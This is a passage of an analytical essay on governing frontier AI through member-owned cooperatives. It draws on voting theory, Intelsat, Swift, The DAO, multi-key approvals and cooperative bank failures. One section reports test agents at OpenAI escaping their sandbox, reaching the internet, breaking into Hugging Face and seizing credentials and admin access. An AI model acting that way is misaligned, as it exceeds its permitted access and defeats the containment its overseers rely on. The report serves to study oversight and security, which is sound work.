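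A member's share of these cases, called swings, is its Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. The largest member has 12 of the 24 swings, which gives it 50 per cent of the power with 40 per cent of the votes. The other four can pass a proposal without it only if they all agree.

| Votes held | Swings when 51 votes are needed | Share of power | Swings when 67 votes are needed | Share of power |
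|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 50% | 10 | 45% |
| 20 (each of two members) | 4 | 17% | 4 | 18% |
| 10 (each of two members) | 2 | 8% | 2 | 9% |

Requiring 67 votes gives the largest member a veto, since the others have only 60 votes between them. Yet that member's power, as measured by the index, falls slightly, so the index is a poor guide if the main worry is that one member could block a shutdown.

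With one vote each and a simple majority, each of the five institutions would have 20 per cent of the power, assuming that every combination of members is equally likely. If the same three institutions always voted together, perhaps because they shared a funder, they would decide everything and the other two would have no power.

#### How Intelsat limited its largest member

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, used weighted voting for 37 years. Governments set it up in 1964, and each named a signatory, often its national telephone operator, to invest and to vote in proportion to its investment. The American signatory, Comsat, also managed the satellites. It started with 61 per cent of the votes, and the rules ensured that it would keep a majority as other countries joined. Comsat could block any decision, but on important matters it needed support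 from members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes to get its own proposals passed.

Other countries wanted a larger say, and new agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each signatory's investment to its use of the network. They also capped any one board member's share of the votes at 40 per cent. A major decision could pass with the support of either at least four board members who held two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the members, however many votes those three held.

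If two-thirds had been the only threshold, a member at the cap would have had a veto, as in the example above. The second route meant that even the largest member needed at least three allies to block a decision. An AI consortium that relied on one very rich member could adopt the same rule.

The United States gave up its majority within nine years, but an international telephone network is of little use unless other countries connect to it. A company or state that supplied most of an AI consortium's chips might be harder to persuade, because it could run the model without the other members and would have less reason to compromise.

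Intelsat's members eventually sold it. Private satellite operators and undersea cables had taken some of its business, and its managers wanted to act faster. Under a US law passed in 2000, it faced restrictions on its access to the American market unless it privatised. It became a company in 2001, with the former signatories as shareholders, and private equity firms bought it in 2005. The voting rules had reduced one country's dominance, but they couldn't protect the organisation from competitors or from a powerful government.

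### Voting on an AI model

Whoever writes the questions for a member vote can strongly influence the result. Suppose a cooperative has three equal-sized groups of members, and each group ranks the options for a new model differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Release the weights | Run a guarded service | Shelve the model |
| Cautious members | Run a guarded service | Shelve the model | Release the weights |
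| Opponents | Shelve the model | Release the weights | Run a guarded service |

The opponents would rather shelve the model, but if it has to be available, they prefer releasing it to everyone over offering a guarded service. Two of the three groups prefer release to a guarded service, two prefer a guarded service to shelving, and two prefer shelving to release. Since no option beats both of the others, the board can get any of the three results in a fair vote by choosing the order. If members first choose between release and a guarded service, release wins and then loses to shelving. If they first choose between shelving and a guarded service, the final result is release. If they first choose between shelving and release, the final result is a guarded service.

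Members also have to understand what they are voting on. At Fagor Electrodomésticos, strategic decisions had become too complex for most worker-members, information reached them poorly, and many left the decisions to managers. The company bought the French manufacturer Brandt for €165 million in 2005 and collapsed eight years later under heavy debt and falling sales. Bretos and colleagues blame the market for the bankruptcy but consider these governance failures important too. Safety tests on a frontier model would be harder to judge than a takeover, and the staff who built the model would usually be best able to explain the results. They might even use the model to write the summary that members read before voting.

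The members who take part may not be typical. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that plans for community control of AI have no good protection against an organised minority, and that activists, academics and professionals tend to be the ones who turn up. A small group can have a lot of influence when few others vote. If 50,000 of a million members vote, a bloc of 5,000 wins whenever slightly more than 44 per cent of the other voters agree with it.

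Someone could also take over a cooperative by buying or inventing members. Suppose a cooperative has 100 million members who each paid $100 to join, and 5 per cent of them vote. A buyer could outvote them all with just over 5 million extra memberships, which would cost about $500 million, a twentieth of what the members paid. The buyer would need far fewer if the real voters were split. Giving each member one vote stops a rich member from openly buying extra votes, but it makes false memberships a cheap way to take over.

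Identity checks would stop most fake members, although AI is making convincing fakes easier to produce. They wouldn't stop a vote buyer from paying real people to join and vote as instructed. Making new members wait a year or two before voting would help, because the buyer would have to plan ahead and the cooperative might notice a sudden surge in membership. But it would also prevent people who joined because they were worried about an imminent decision from voting on it.

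Even with honest elections, one vast cooperative could concentrate power. If a board of 12 decided by majority, seven people could control a model that 100 million members owned. Control would be hardly more dispersed than at OpenAI, where the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors choose the company's board. The members could vote the seven out, which the public can't do at OpenAI. But Scholz and Tortorici, who favour cooperatives, acknowledge that charismatic leaders and close circles of friends can have outsized influence in them. If the cooperative had displaced most of its competitors, dissatisfied members would have few alternatives.

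### Safeguards against capture

Drawing delegates by lot is probably the best protection against an organised minority. A group with a tenth of the members could win every seat in an election if few others voted, but it would get only about 10 of 100 seats on average in a random draw. The draw would also produce delegates who hadn't sought power. Many of those chosen would decline, so the cooperative would need to pay delegates and make sure those who accepted resembled the wider membership. Delegates would know little about AI at first and could depend heavily on the staff, so they should be able to hire their own experts and put their own questions on the agenda.

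Term limits would have prevented a 42-year stay on the Cherryland board. They make it harder for directors to build personal networks and control who succeeds them. But they also remove the directors who have learned enough to challenge the managers. When American states limited legislators' terms in the 1990s, influence generally shifted to governors. At an AI cooperative, it would probably shift to the chief executive and senior engineers. Staggered terms of perhaps three years, with a maximum of nine years in total, would keep some experience on the board.

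Neither measure would stop members from selling the model. An asset lock would stop them by sending the proceeds of any sale to another cooperative or a public purpose, so members would gain nothing. British community benefit societies can adopt a lock that their members can't later vote away. READ-COOP requires every co-owner to agree to a sale, but in a cooperative with a million members, that rule would let any one of them block even a sensible merger. A lock also needs to cover more than outright sales, because a board could keep the weights and still give away most of their value by granting one company a cheap, exclusive licence for 20 years.

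Members can also limit conflict by deciding fewer things together. In Schneider's plan for a university cooperative, each campus could choose which models to offer and what standing instructions to give them, while the central body ran the shared machines. This answers part of Hansmann's objection, since a medical school and an art college wouldn't have to agree on everything. Members would still have to decide together whether to train a stronger model or release its weights, because those decisions affect all of them.

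Having several rival cooperatives would do the most to prevent one organisation from becoming too powerful. Members could compare them and switch, and a group that took over one would not control the others. But building separate models would cost more. If 100 million people split evenly into two cooperatives, each with its own $10 billion model, each person would pay $200 instead of $100, and there would be a second set of weights to guard. Sharing one model would be cheaper, but whoever held its weights would have power over all of the cooperatives.

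Cosmos Institute would rather rely on many different institutions than on many owners. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that used an unsafe model, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a public buyer could refuse to buy the model. These bodies already exist and don't depend on high voter turnout. They could check a cooperative as easily as a company, but they could only check how people use a model. Cosmos Institute accepts that this approach would leave frontier model development to a few labs.

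## Can many owners keep a model secure and act quickly?

A cooperative with a million members doesn't have to give them all access to its model. Members could vote on who may use it and when to withdraw it, while a few dozen vetted employees guarded the weights. READ-COOP already separates voting from access. Terras and colleagues explain that its members take part in decisions while its core software stays closed. But READ-COOP's model reads old handwriting, so few thieves would want it. A frontier cooperative would have to protect its weights from foreign intelligence services, and in an emergency its staff would have to act long before the members could meet.

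### What guarding the weights requires

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Several leading labs have since used this scale as a reference. The lowest level keeps out amateurs, and the middle one should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The highest should withstand the best-equipped states when stealing the model is their top priority. RAND expected a lab to need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

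Most of the measures limit the ways to reach the model's weights. The operator keeps only a few copies, on machines it monitors closely. Few employees have access, and none can copy the weights without a second person's approval. Encryption protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but the chips must decrypt them to run the model, so the operator also needs hardware that hides them from its own administrators. In its technical report on the July 2026 break-in by its agents, OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each aim, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. It also recommends testing the controls continuously, because routine system changes can accidentally open gaps.

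Operators can also limit how fast data leaves the machines. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A thief could copy it in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second. A written answer is only a few kilobytes, so ordinary users would hardly notice the limit on a small service. A popular service would need a higher limit or many separate outgoing connections. The limit gives the guards time to notice a theft, but doesn't prevent one.

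A cooperative could buy the same equipment and hire the same specialists as a company, so most of this security work doesn't depend on who owns the model. The budget might, because members notice a higher bill more readily than a theft that was prevented. Investors can be short-sighted too, but a theft would lower the price of their shares, whereas a cooperative's members can usually redeem theirs for no more than face value.

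Secrecy is more awkward because members can reasonably ask how well the board protects their model, but a full answer would help a thief, who could join by buying a share. The cooperative could let a small vetted panel inspect the defences and tell everyone else whether they are adequate. The other members would have to trust the panel, much as the public has to trust the outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic.

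A cooperative cannot vet a million members, but it does not need to if they have no access to the weights. Elected directors are harder to handle, because members might choose someone who would fail a security check. The cooperative could check candidates before the election, though this would give the checkers some power over who can stand. Alternatively, it could withhold sensitive details from directors, but they would then find it harder to supervise the staff. Checking candidates first seems better, provided that those rejected can appeal.

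Members in rival states pose the hardest problem. The government that hosts the data centre could forbid the cooperative to serve them, and their own governments could press them to help steal the model. Corporate labs already face some of this risk because they hire researchers from many countries. Cosmos Institute would leave most decisions about the use of AI to professional bodies and other specialised institutions, but it thinks securing frontier weights needs coordination by a state or between states. A cooperative would therefore probably need at least one government's help, and that government would gain influence over the model.

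### How Swift deals with insecure members

Swift, a payment messaging network owned by banks, has served members in rival states for decades. It connects about 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories. These institutions use the network, but Swift's own staff run it.

Central banks from several countries oversee Swift together. *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, a Financial Forum article by the head of Swift oversight at the National Bank of Belgium, describes the arrangement, which the G10 central banks formalised in 1997. The Belgian bank leads because Swift is headquartered in Belgium, and its dedicated team follows Swift's work every day. One international group carries out technical checks, and a more senior one sets strategy. They look at how Swift manages risk, protects information, keeps its service running, plans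 its technology and communicates with users. A wider forum includes other G20 central banks.

For most of that time the overseers relied on persuasion. In 2025 Belgium passed a law, which was due to take effect in early 2026, that gives the National Bank of Belgium stronger powers to obtain information and enforce its requirements. The law also requires a two-tier board and tests of whether directors are fit for the job, according to *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (Vincent Versluys, 2025). In October, Swift (2026) announced a new 15-member Supervisory Board. Swift says independent directors will chair its committees, including those for risk and technology.

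An AI cooperative could copy this arrangement. Overseers from several states could inspect its security without giving every member the details, and directors would have to pass a check outside the members' control. But Swift has to obey the authorities where it is based. In 2022 the European Union ordered it to disconnect several Russian banks. Shared oversight didn't protect those banks, and it wouldn't protect members of an AI cooperative whose governments fell out with its host country.

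#### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment instructions for $951 million. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York processed $101 million of these payments, according to PwC's *SWIFT Customer Security Programme*, and the thieves got away with about $81 million. Euromoney's *Swift measures highlight external bank cyber vulnerabilities* notes that the breach wasn't due to a flaw in Swift's own network. A bank in Ecuador also lost money to fraudulent messages, while a bank in Vietnam stopped a similar attack.

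A secure centre was therefore not enough. HSF Kramer's *SWIFT publishes mandatory controls for customers* (2017) describes a 2017 speech in which a senior British regulator used the case to warn that one member's weaknesses can endanger a whole payment network.

Swift launched its Customer Security Programme in June 2016, about four months after the theft. On 27 September, Swift (2016) announced that every customer would have to meet 16 security controls and could choose to report on 11 more. The board had approved the plan unanimously. Swift then consulted its members and published the final controls on 31 March 2017, followed by the rules for applying them on 22 May (Swift, 2017). Customers had until 31 December 2017 to report whether they complied, and until the end of 2018, almost three years after the theft, to comply in full.

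Swift said that 89 per cent of its customers had reported by the first deadline, and that they sent over 99 per cent of the main type of message on its network. About 1,200 of its roughly 11,000 customers at the time had missed the deadline. That result is good for a payment network, where the largest banks send most of the money, but it would be poor for a consortium that gave each member a copy of a model, because a thief needs only one copy and could take it from the smallest member.

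Members also assessed their own security at first. Swift now requires an independent assessment, though a bank's own risk or audit department can carry it out, according to Swift's *Customer Security Programme*. Banks can share their results with the banks they deal with, and supervisors can see them too, so a careless bank may lose business. The 2026 version of the programme has 26 mandatory controls, according to Deloitte. The Swift official in charge of the programme told Reuters in October 2017 that attacks were continuing but the new controls had helped to stop many of them (Reuters' *Hackers still targeting bank messaging system* (2017)). This is fairly weak evidence that the programme worked, because it comes from the person running it.

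Swift could impose these rules because few banks can do without it. A new AI cooperative would have less leverage over its members, so it should assume that some of their systems are insecure. That is another reason to give members access to a central model instead of copies, since the cooperative could then block a hacked account.

### Thirty-three days at The DAO

Swift could spend years improving its members' security because its network kept working in the meantime, but the DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016, had only hours to act. The fund ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and its members voted on investments in proportion to the tokens they had bought. This voting rule made it closer to a company than to a cooperative, but it is still a useful test of what happens when members' votes control the software directly.

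The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the fund had raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $150 million. The program let members withdraw their share, but it sent the money before reducing their balance. An attacker wrote code that repeatedly requested another payment before the previous one had finished, and took about 3.6 million ether.

| Date in 2016 | What happened | Time from the attack |
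|---|---|---|
| 3 June | The developers propose a freeze on new investments until they have fixed weaknesses in the code | 14 days before |
| 17 June | The attack begins, and Ethereum's developers propose a response within hours | Same day |
| 21 June | Volunteers use the same flaw to move most of the remaining money to safety | 4 days |
| 28 June | Developers abandon their first plan to freeze the stolen money after others find a flaw in it | 11 days |
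| 20 July | Most of the network adopts a change that returns the money | 33 days |

The members' votes did almost nothing to help. An ordinary proposal needed at least two weeks of debate, so even one put forward on 3 June could not have passed before the day of the attack. Ethereum's developers, the operators of its computers and volunteers with the skill to repeat the attack acted instead, without a mandate from the fund's members. Ether holders had an informal vote on the final change, but those who took part held only about 5 per cent of the currency.

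The money was recovered largely because the fund's code happened to hold the stolen ether in a separate account for 27 days, which gave the network time to agree on a remedy before the attacker could spend it. A thief could use stolen model weights without any such delay. Some users also rejected the remedy and kept running the old version of the blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Someone with a copy of a model could likewise ignore a cooperative's vote.

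The DAO's members had given nobody the power to pause the program, so the case doesn't prove that every member-owned organisation would be as slow in an emergency. A cooperative could easily give someone that power, though it would then have to trust whoever held it.

### How quickly OpenAI responded

A company with one chain of command can also be slow. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security holes, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material that would help them with the test. According to an independent review described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack and 1,200 exchanged messages.

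The dates below come from OpenAI's own report, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through another flaw |
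| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert leads to an investigation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with that family of models and locked down the weights |

Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. By the time of the alert, the agents had been reaching the internet for eleven and a half days, about as long as a thief would need to copy a terabyte at 1 megabyte a second. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July.

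Even five and a half hours was enough time for the agents to read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, take control of one of the underlying machines and create an administrator account. Locking down the weights took another four days, and staff found one more version of the model still in use on 29 July. Vetting employees does not protect against an intrusion by the model itself.

Stopping the tests on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents later used a different flaw, but it would have given staff a reason to look more closely at what the agents were doing. The staff on call had an alert that day and saw no need to stop. Nobody had to wait for shareholders or the board. OpenAI now plans to define which warning signs require a response and who can decide to pause or end an activity.

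Member ownership wouldn't have slowed OpenAI's response if the same staff had had the same powers. It could have slowed it if staff had hesitated to interrupt work that members had voted for, or had needed an elected committee's permission. Giving each member a vote also wouldn't have helped anyone recognise the first alert. OpenAI's response was too slow to serve as a standard, so a fair target for a cooperative would be to stop a dangerous run within minutes of recognising the danger.

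### Would users vote to deny themselves access?

Sometimes the safest decision is to withhold a model that works well. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

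A small group made that decision about two months of other people's access, whereas members of a user cooperative would have been voting on their own access. Suppose that 100 million members would each gain $50 from an immediate release, and that the release carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice what the members gain. But each member's share is only $1.25, so a member who thinks only of their own interests will vote for release.

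Shareholders have much the same incentive, since they collect the profits while other people bear most of the harm. Replacing them with users doesn't remove the problem, because users of a hacking model may bear very few of the consequences of the rules they set. Cosmos Institute notes that users did bear the consequences of their own rules in the lasting commons that Ostrom studied.

People can also want access for good reasons. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Members with similar experiences might vote against a restriction even if they cared a lot about safety. Fable's restrictions also caused a backlash among users, according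 to a newspaper report cited by Asawa and Gonzalez.

Members sometimes accept limits on themselves, as when Nationwide's members narrowly turned down a windfall in 1998. A cooperative's members might agree to a delay if it had a fixed end date, or if they could see that security teams were using the time to repair vulnerable software. Choosing those teams would be harder for a cooperative than it was for Anthropic, because early access would favour some members over others who had paid the same. The members could agree on the criteria before anyone knew who would benefit.

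It would be safer still for members to vote on general policy before any particular model existed. They could set a level of danger above which the cooperative would withhold a model, and outside testers could judge whether a new model exceeded it. Members might relax the rule later, but they would have to do so openly, and a waiting period could stop them from changing it for a model they were eager to use.

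### Five keyholders

Somebody still has to carry out these decisions, and a cooperative could divide that power too. It could give five people a digital key each and set its machines to accept an order only when enough of them approve. Suppose that each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when needed, and that these chances are independent.

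With three approvals required, a wrongful order needs at least three corrupt keyholders:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. Replacing 5 per cent with 10 per cent in the same sum gives a 0.86 per cent chance that at least three are unreachable, which would leave the others unable to act.

| Approvals required | Risk of wrongful approval | Risk of failure to act |
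|---|---|---|
| One person holding the only key | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders is much better than relying on a single keyholder, both for preventing wrongful orders and for being able to act in an emergency. Requiring all five makes a wrongful order almost impossible, but the group couldn't act in two out of five emergencies.

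The figures for failure to act are a little too low, because a corrupt keyholder could also refuse to approve a necessary order. Each keyholder would then have a 14.5 per cent chance of being either corrupt or unreachable. The risk of failure would rise to about 2.4 per cent if three approvals were required and 0.2 per cent if two were.

#### Why independence is doubtful

The assumption of independence is much weaker. If all five work for the cooperative, one manager can put pressure on them all. If they live in the same country, one government can give them all the same order. They may use the same brand of security device or rely on the same engineer to explain what they are approving. A cyberattack that cut off the phones would make all of them unreachable at once, probably when the cooperative needed them most.

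Even a small shared risk can outweigh all the others. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a single event corrupts every keyholder, the risk of wrongful approval under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent. Adding keyholders would hardly reduce that risk.

In March 2022, thieves stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a system for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Withdrawals required five of nine keys, but one company, Sky Mavis, held four of them and still had permission to use a fifth that belonged to another organisation. The thieves got all five by breaking into Sky Mavis.

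A cooperative should therefore choose keyholders from different employers, countries and professions, and give them different equipment and separate sources of technical advice. One might work for the cooperative and the others for a university, a consumer group or a foreign safety institute. This would reduce the shared risks but couldn't remove them, because all five would be approving orders for the same machines. The keys would be useless if an administrator could bypass them.

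#### Stopping should be easier than releasing

Stopping a model should also need fewer approvals than releasing its weights. Keyholders can restart a model they stopped by mistake, but they can't recall weights they released. Failing to stop a dangerous model could be disastrous, while failing to release one on a given day usually only delays it. The 41 per cent failure rate that makes five approvals unworkable for an emergency stop is therefore tolerable for a release.

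Requiring only one approval to stop the service is risky because, according to the table, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the five keyholders is corrupt. That person could demand a ransom or take a competitor's money to shut the service down, which could harm hospitals or businesses that rely on the model. Requiring two approvals cuts the risk to 2.3 per cent and still leaves only a very small chance of failing to act. A cooperative could let any employee acting alone pause a test or block one account, where a mistake does little damage, and require two keyholders to stop the whole service.

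### Emergency powers and review by members

Members would need to approve these powers before an emergency. The periods and thresholds below are only one possible arrangement.

| Action | Who can approve it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one test or block one account | Any employee on call | 24 hours, unless a senior colleague extends it |
| Stop the whole service | Two of five keyholders | 7 days, unless the elected board extends it to 30 |
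| Restart the service after a stop | Three of five keyholders | Until someone stops it again |
| Keep the service closed beyond 30 days | A vote of the members or their delegates | As long as they decide |
| Release the weights | A vote of the members and all five keyholders | Permanently |

Thirty days would leave enough time to call an urgent general meeting, which needs 15 days' notice under the EU regulation on cooperatives. The emergency powers would only allow people to stop activities. Nobody could use an emergency to release weights, train a stronger model, expel critics or postpone an election. Without these limits, a leader who can declare an emergency could use one to escape the members' control.

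With an expiry date, a dangerous model goes back into service if the members can't agree before the stop lapses. Requiring three keyholders to approve the restart prevents the model from restarting automatically, but it also lets three reluctant keyholders keep a model out of service against the members' wishes. The members should be able to replace keyholders, but only after a delay, so that an angry majority can't appoint three new ones and restart the model the same day. A month might be a reasonable compromise.

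After each use of these powers, a panel of members should examine what happened. The cooperative could choose the panel by lot, then vet those willing to serve so they could read the confidential records. The panel would publish its findings without details useful to a thief. If it found that a keyholder or manager had acted in bad faith, the members could dismiss that person. An honest mistake in stopping a model shouldn't be punished, because punishment would make the next person on call hesitate.

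A panel should review serious alerts after which nobody stopped anything, as well as the shutdowns, because a missed shutdown is a more dangerous mistake than an unnecessary one. It should ask who saw each alert and what they knew. At OpenAI, the alert of 27 June would have been one such alert.

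## Who answers when something goes wrong?

A panel of members can find out why nobody acted on an alert. But suppose the model had already helped criminals empty the bank accounts of people outside the cooperative. Those people would want compensation, and a regulator would want to prevent it from happening again.

A cooperative could treat its members well but still fail everyone else. Its accountability to members depends on whether they can question directors and vote them out. Whether regulators and courts can hold it accountable depends on whether the law applies to it and whether anyone enforces that law. For non-members harmed by the model, the most important question is whether the cooperative has enough money to compensate them.

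### What members and shareholders can do

Members sometimes have weaker rights than shareholders. In his *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (2014), Lord Myners, a former government minister, compared three British organisations: the supermarket company Sainsbury's, the building society Nationwide, and the Co-operative Group, a consumer cooperative best known for its food shops. The table draws on his report and adds the public for comparison.

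| Right | Sainsbury's shareholders | Nationwide members | Individual members of the Co-operative Group, early 2014 | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at a general meeting | Yes, with one vote per share | Yes, with one vote each | No, regional delegates voted | No |
| Elect directors | Yes | Yes | Only through local committees | No |
| Remove a director | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Under English law, whether members could remove a director depended on their cooperative's own rules. The Co-operative Group's rules gave that power only to the board, and only in limited circumstances. The founders of an AI cooperative would therefore need its rules to state that members can remove directors, instead of assuming that ownership includes that right.

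Anyone can read these organisations' published accounts, but only members and shareholders can question the directors at a meeting, and only if the rules let them attend.

Directors of an English cooperative owe their duties to the cooperative itself, not to the members who elected them, according to a legal note in Myners's report. If artists elected a director to oppose a new image model, the director could explain the artists' views but would have to vote for whatever was best for the cooperative and its members as a whole. Simply following the artists' instructions would be a breach of duty. Directors should also consider non-members, but only because doing so may benefit the cooperative in the longer term.

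### When the reserves run out

Members of a cooperative normally have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but nothing more. Suppose a million members paid $100 each, and the cooperative spent $80 million of this on training a model, leaving $20 million in cash and $50 million of insurance. If a court awarded $1 billion to people harmed by the model, they could collect $70 million, or 7 per cent, plus whatever the cooperative's other assets sold for.

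The model's weights would probably be the most valuable of those assets. After a serious accident, an administrator raising money for creditors might sell the weights to the highest bidder, and a company could end up owning the model. An asset lock wouldn't necessarily prevent the sale, because it normally covers only what remains after the cooperative has paid its debts.

Shareholders have limited liability too, so the main difference is how much money the organisation has. Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, whereas a cooperative that had passed its surplus to members through low prices might have almost nothing in reserve.

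### The Co-operative Bank

In June 2013 the Co-operative Bank, which the Co-operative Group owned, announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, the money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. The Bank and the Group asked Sir Christopher Kelly, a former senior civil servant, to find out why.

*Failings in management and governance* (Kelly, 2014) traces much of the shortfall to the Bank's merger in August 2009 with Britannia, a building society larger than the Bank. Britannia had £3.7 billion of corporate loans, many of them on commercial property, and the Bank made only a cursory check of the riskiest ones. It allowed £284 million for losses on these loans, but by June 2013 the losses had reached £802 million. A failed computer project added almost £300 million to the shortfall. The Bank also set aside £269 million to compensate customers for mis-sold insurance.

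The regulator raised the Co-operative Bank's capital requirement from £1.9 billion in 2009 to £3.4 billion in January 2013, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. An investor-owned bank might have sold new shares, but the Bank belonged to a mutual, the Co-operative Group, and had to rely on its own profits and on money from the Group. It also didn't get the regular scrutiny that analysts give listed banks.

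#### Elected directors without banking experience

Only about 250,000 of the Group's roughly 7.6 million members, or just over 3 per cent, took part in elections. They elected local committees, whose members chose the regional boards and 15 of the Group's 20 directors. Candidates for those 15 seats had to come from the regional boards and meet other conditions, which left only about 35 eligible people by Myners's count.

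None of the 15 had held a senior job in a bank. Kelly reports an allegation that some needed basic financial terms explained to them. In 2010 the Group chose Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister, to chair the Bank's board over a candidate who had worked in financial services for more than 40 years. Even Birchall (2014), a sympathetic scholar of cooperatives, concludes that governance was a major cause of the Group's troubles.

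Others share the blame with the elected amateurs. Kelly holds the Bank's executives responsible for its many poor decisions and considers the Bank's board at least as culpable as the Group's. The Bank's board included several people with banking experience, but independent directors were a minority on it until 2013. Its two experienced deputy chairs came to oppose a plan to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, yet the negotiations continued. The regulator had also approved Flowers's appointment. Kelly says his criticism applies to the Group's particular system, not to cooperatives in general.

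The rescue converted much of the Bank's debt into capital. Its bondholders provided about £1.2 billion in this way, and the Group agreed to contribute £333 million. Individual members didn't have to pay anything, but the Group's stake in the Bank fell from 100 to 30 per cent.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA censures Co-operative Bank for serious risk management and transparency failings* (2015) criticised the Bank for not being open with its regulators. The authority censured the Bank publicly instead of fining it. A fine would have taken capital from a bank that was still trying to rebuild its reserves. Regulators would face the same difficulty in punishing an AI cooperative with small reserves.

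#### Which reforms followed

Myners recommended replacing the Group's board with an independent chair, six or seven other independent directors and two executives. Members would elect them directly, with one vote each, from candidates screened by a committee. A council of about 50 people, mostly elected members, would question the board and protect the Group's values.

Myners rejected keeping two elected lay directors as a gesture, comparing it to making Manchester United field players from a much weaker club. John Thanassoulis of Warwick Business School disagreed, warning in the University of Warwick's *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices* that without members on the board, the independent directors would be "almost unassailable".

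In August 2014, the Group's members settled on a compromise that gave the board an independent majority, kept three seats for directors nominated by members, created a council of 100, and gave every member a direct vote. This seems a sensible starting point for an AI cooperative too. Directors need to understand a safety report well enough to challenge the engineers who wrote it, but members also need some directors from outside that professional circle.

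### The credit unions' own banks

American credit unions are savings cooperatives, and they jointly own a second layer of cooperatives called corporate credit unions. The corporates manage the credit unions' spare cash and process their payments. At the end of 2007 there were 8,101 credit unions and 27 corporates, plus U.S. Central, which provided the same services to the corporates. This structure is similar to a consortium that universities or hospitals might form to own an AI model.

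The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), the federal regulator, seized five of the corporates, two in 2009 and three in 2010. Together, the five had held 75 per cent of all the corporates' assets. GAO's *National Credit Union Administration* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, found that they had put too much money into private-label mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of home loans without a government guarantee.

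Inexperience is a less convincing explanation here than at the Co-operative Group, because most of the corporates' directors ran credit unions. Competition may have mattered more. Credit unions wanted a good return on their spare cash and could move that cash to another corporate or an investment firm, so a cautious corporate risked losing business. Members of an AI consortium could put similar pressure on its managers by threatening to leave for a more capable model.

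#### Who paid for the losses

The credit unions that had invested capital in the five failed corporate credit unions initially lost $5.6 billion of it. Every other federally insured credit union then had to contribute too, even if it had never dealt with a failed corporate. NCUA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the law required the agency to divide these charges according to each credit union's insured deposits, and that the agency wanted to spare taxpayers.

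The charges came to $4.8 billion, or about $650,000 for the average credit union and $50 for each of the 92 million members. The regulator recovered part of the money by suing the banks that had sold the securities. In July 2010 it expected losses of $13.9 billion to $16.1 billion, according to NCUA's *Resolution Costs Detail*, but the estimate at the end of 2021, from NCUA's *Corporate System Resolution*, was much lower.

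| Estimated cost of the failures, end of 2021 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 8.7 |
| Recovered through legal action | 3.8 |
| Remaining cost | 4.9 |
| Share borne by insured credit unions generally | 2.0 |
| Share borne by those that had invested capital | 2.9 |

Some investors in the five corporates are still waiting for their money. The regulator approved another $71 million in payments in 2026. But judging by the figures in NCUA's *Corporate Capital Distribution Process*, those who put capital into Western, one of the five, will probably get nothing.

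Sharing the losses protected taxpayers and kept the payment system running, though it made careful credit unions pay for other people's mistakes. The regulator sued Western's former directors and managers. In 2011, a federal judge dismissed the claims against the directors, because the law gives directors wide protection for honest business decisions, but allowed the claims against the managers to go ahead.

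#### What the regulator changed

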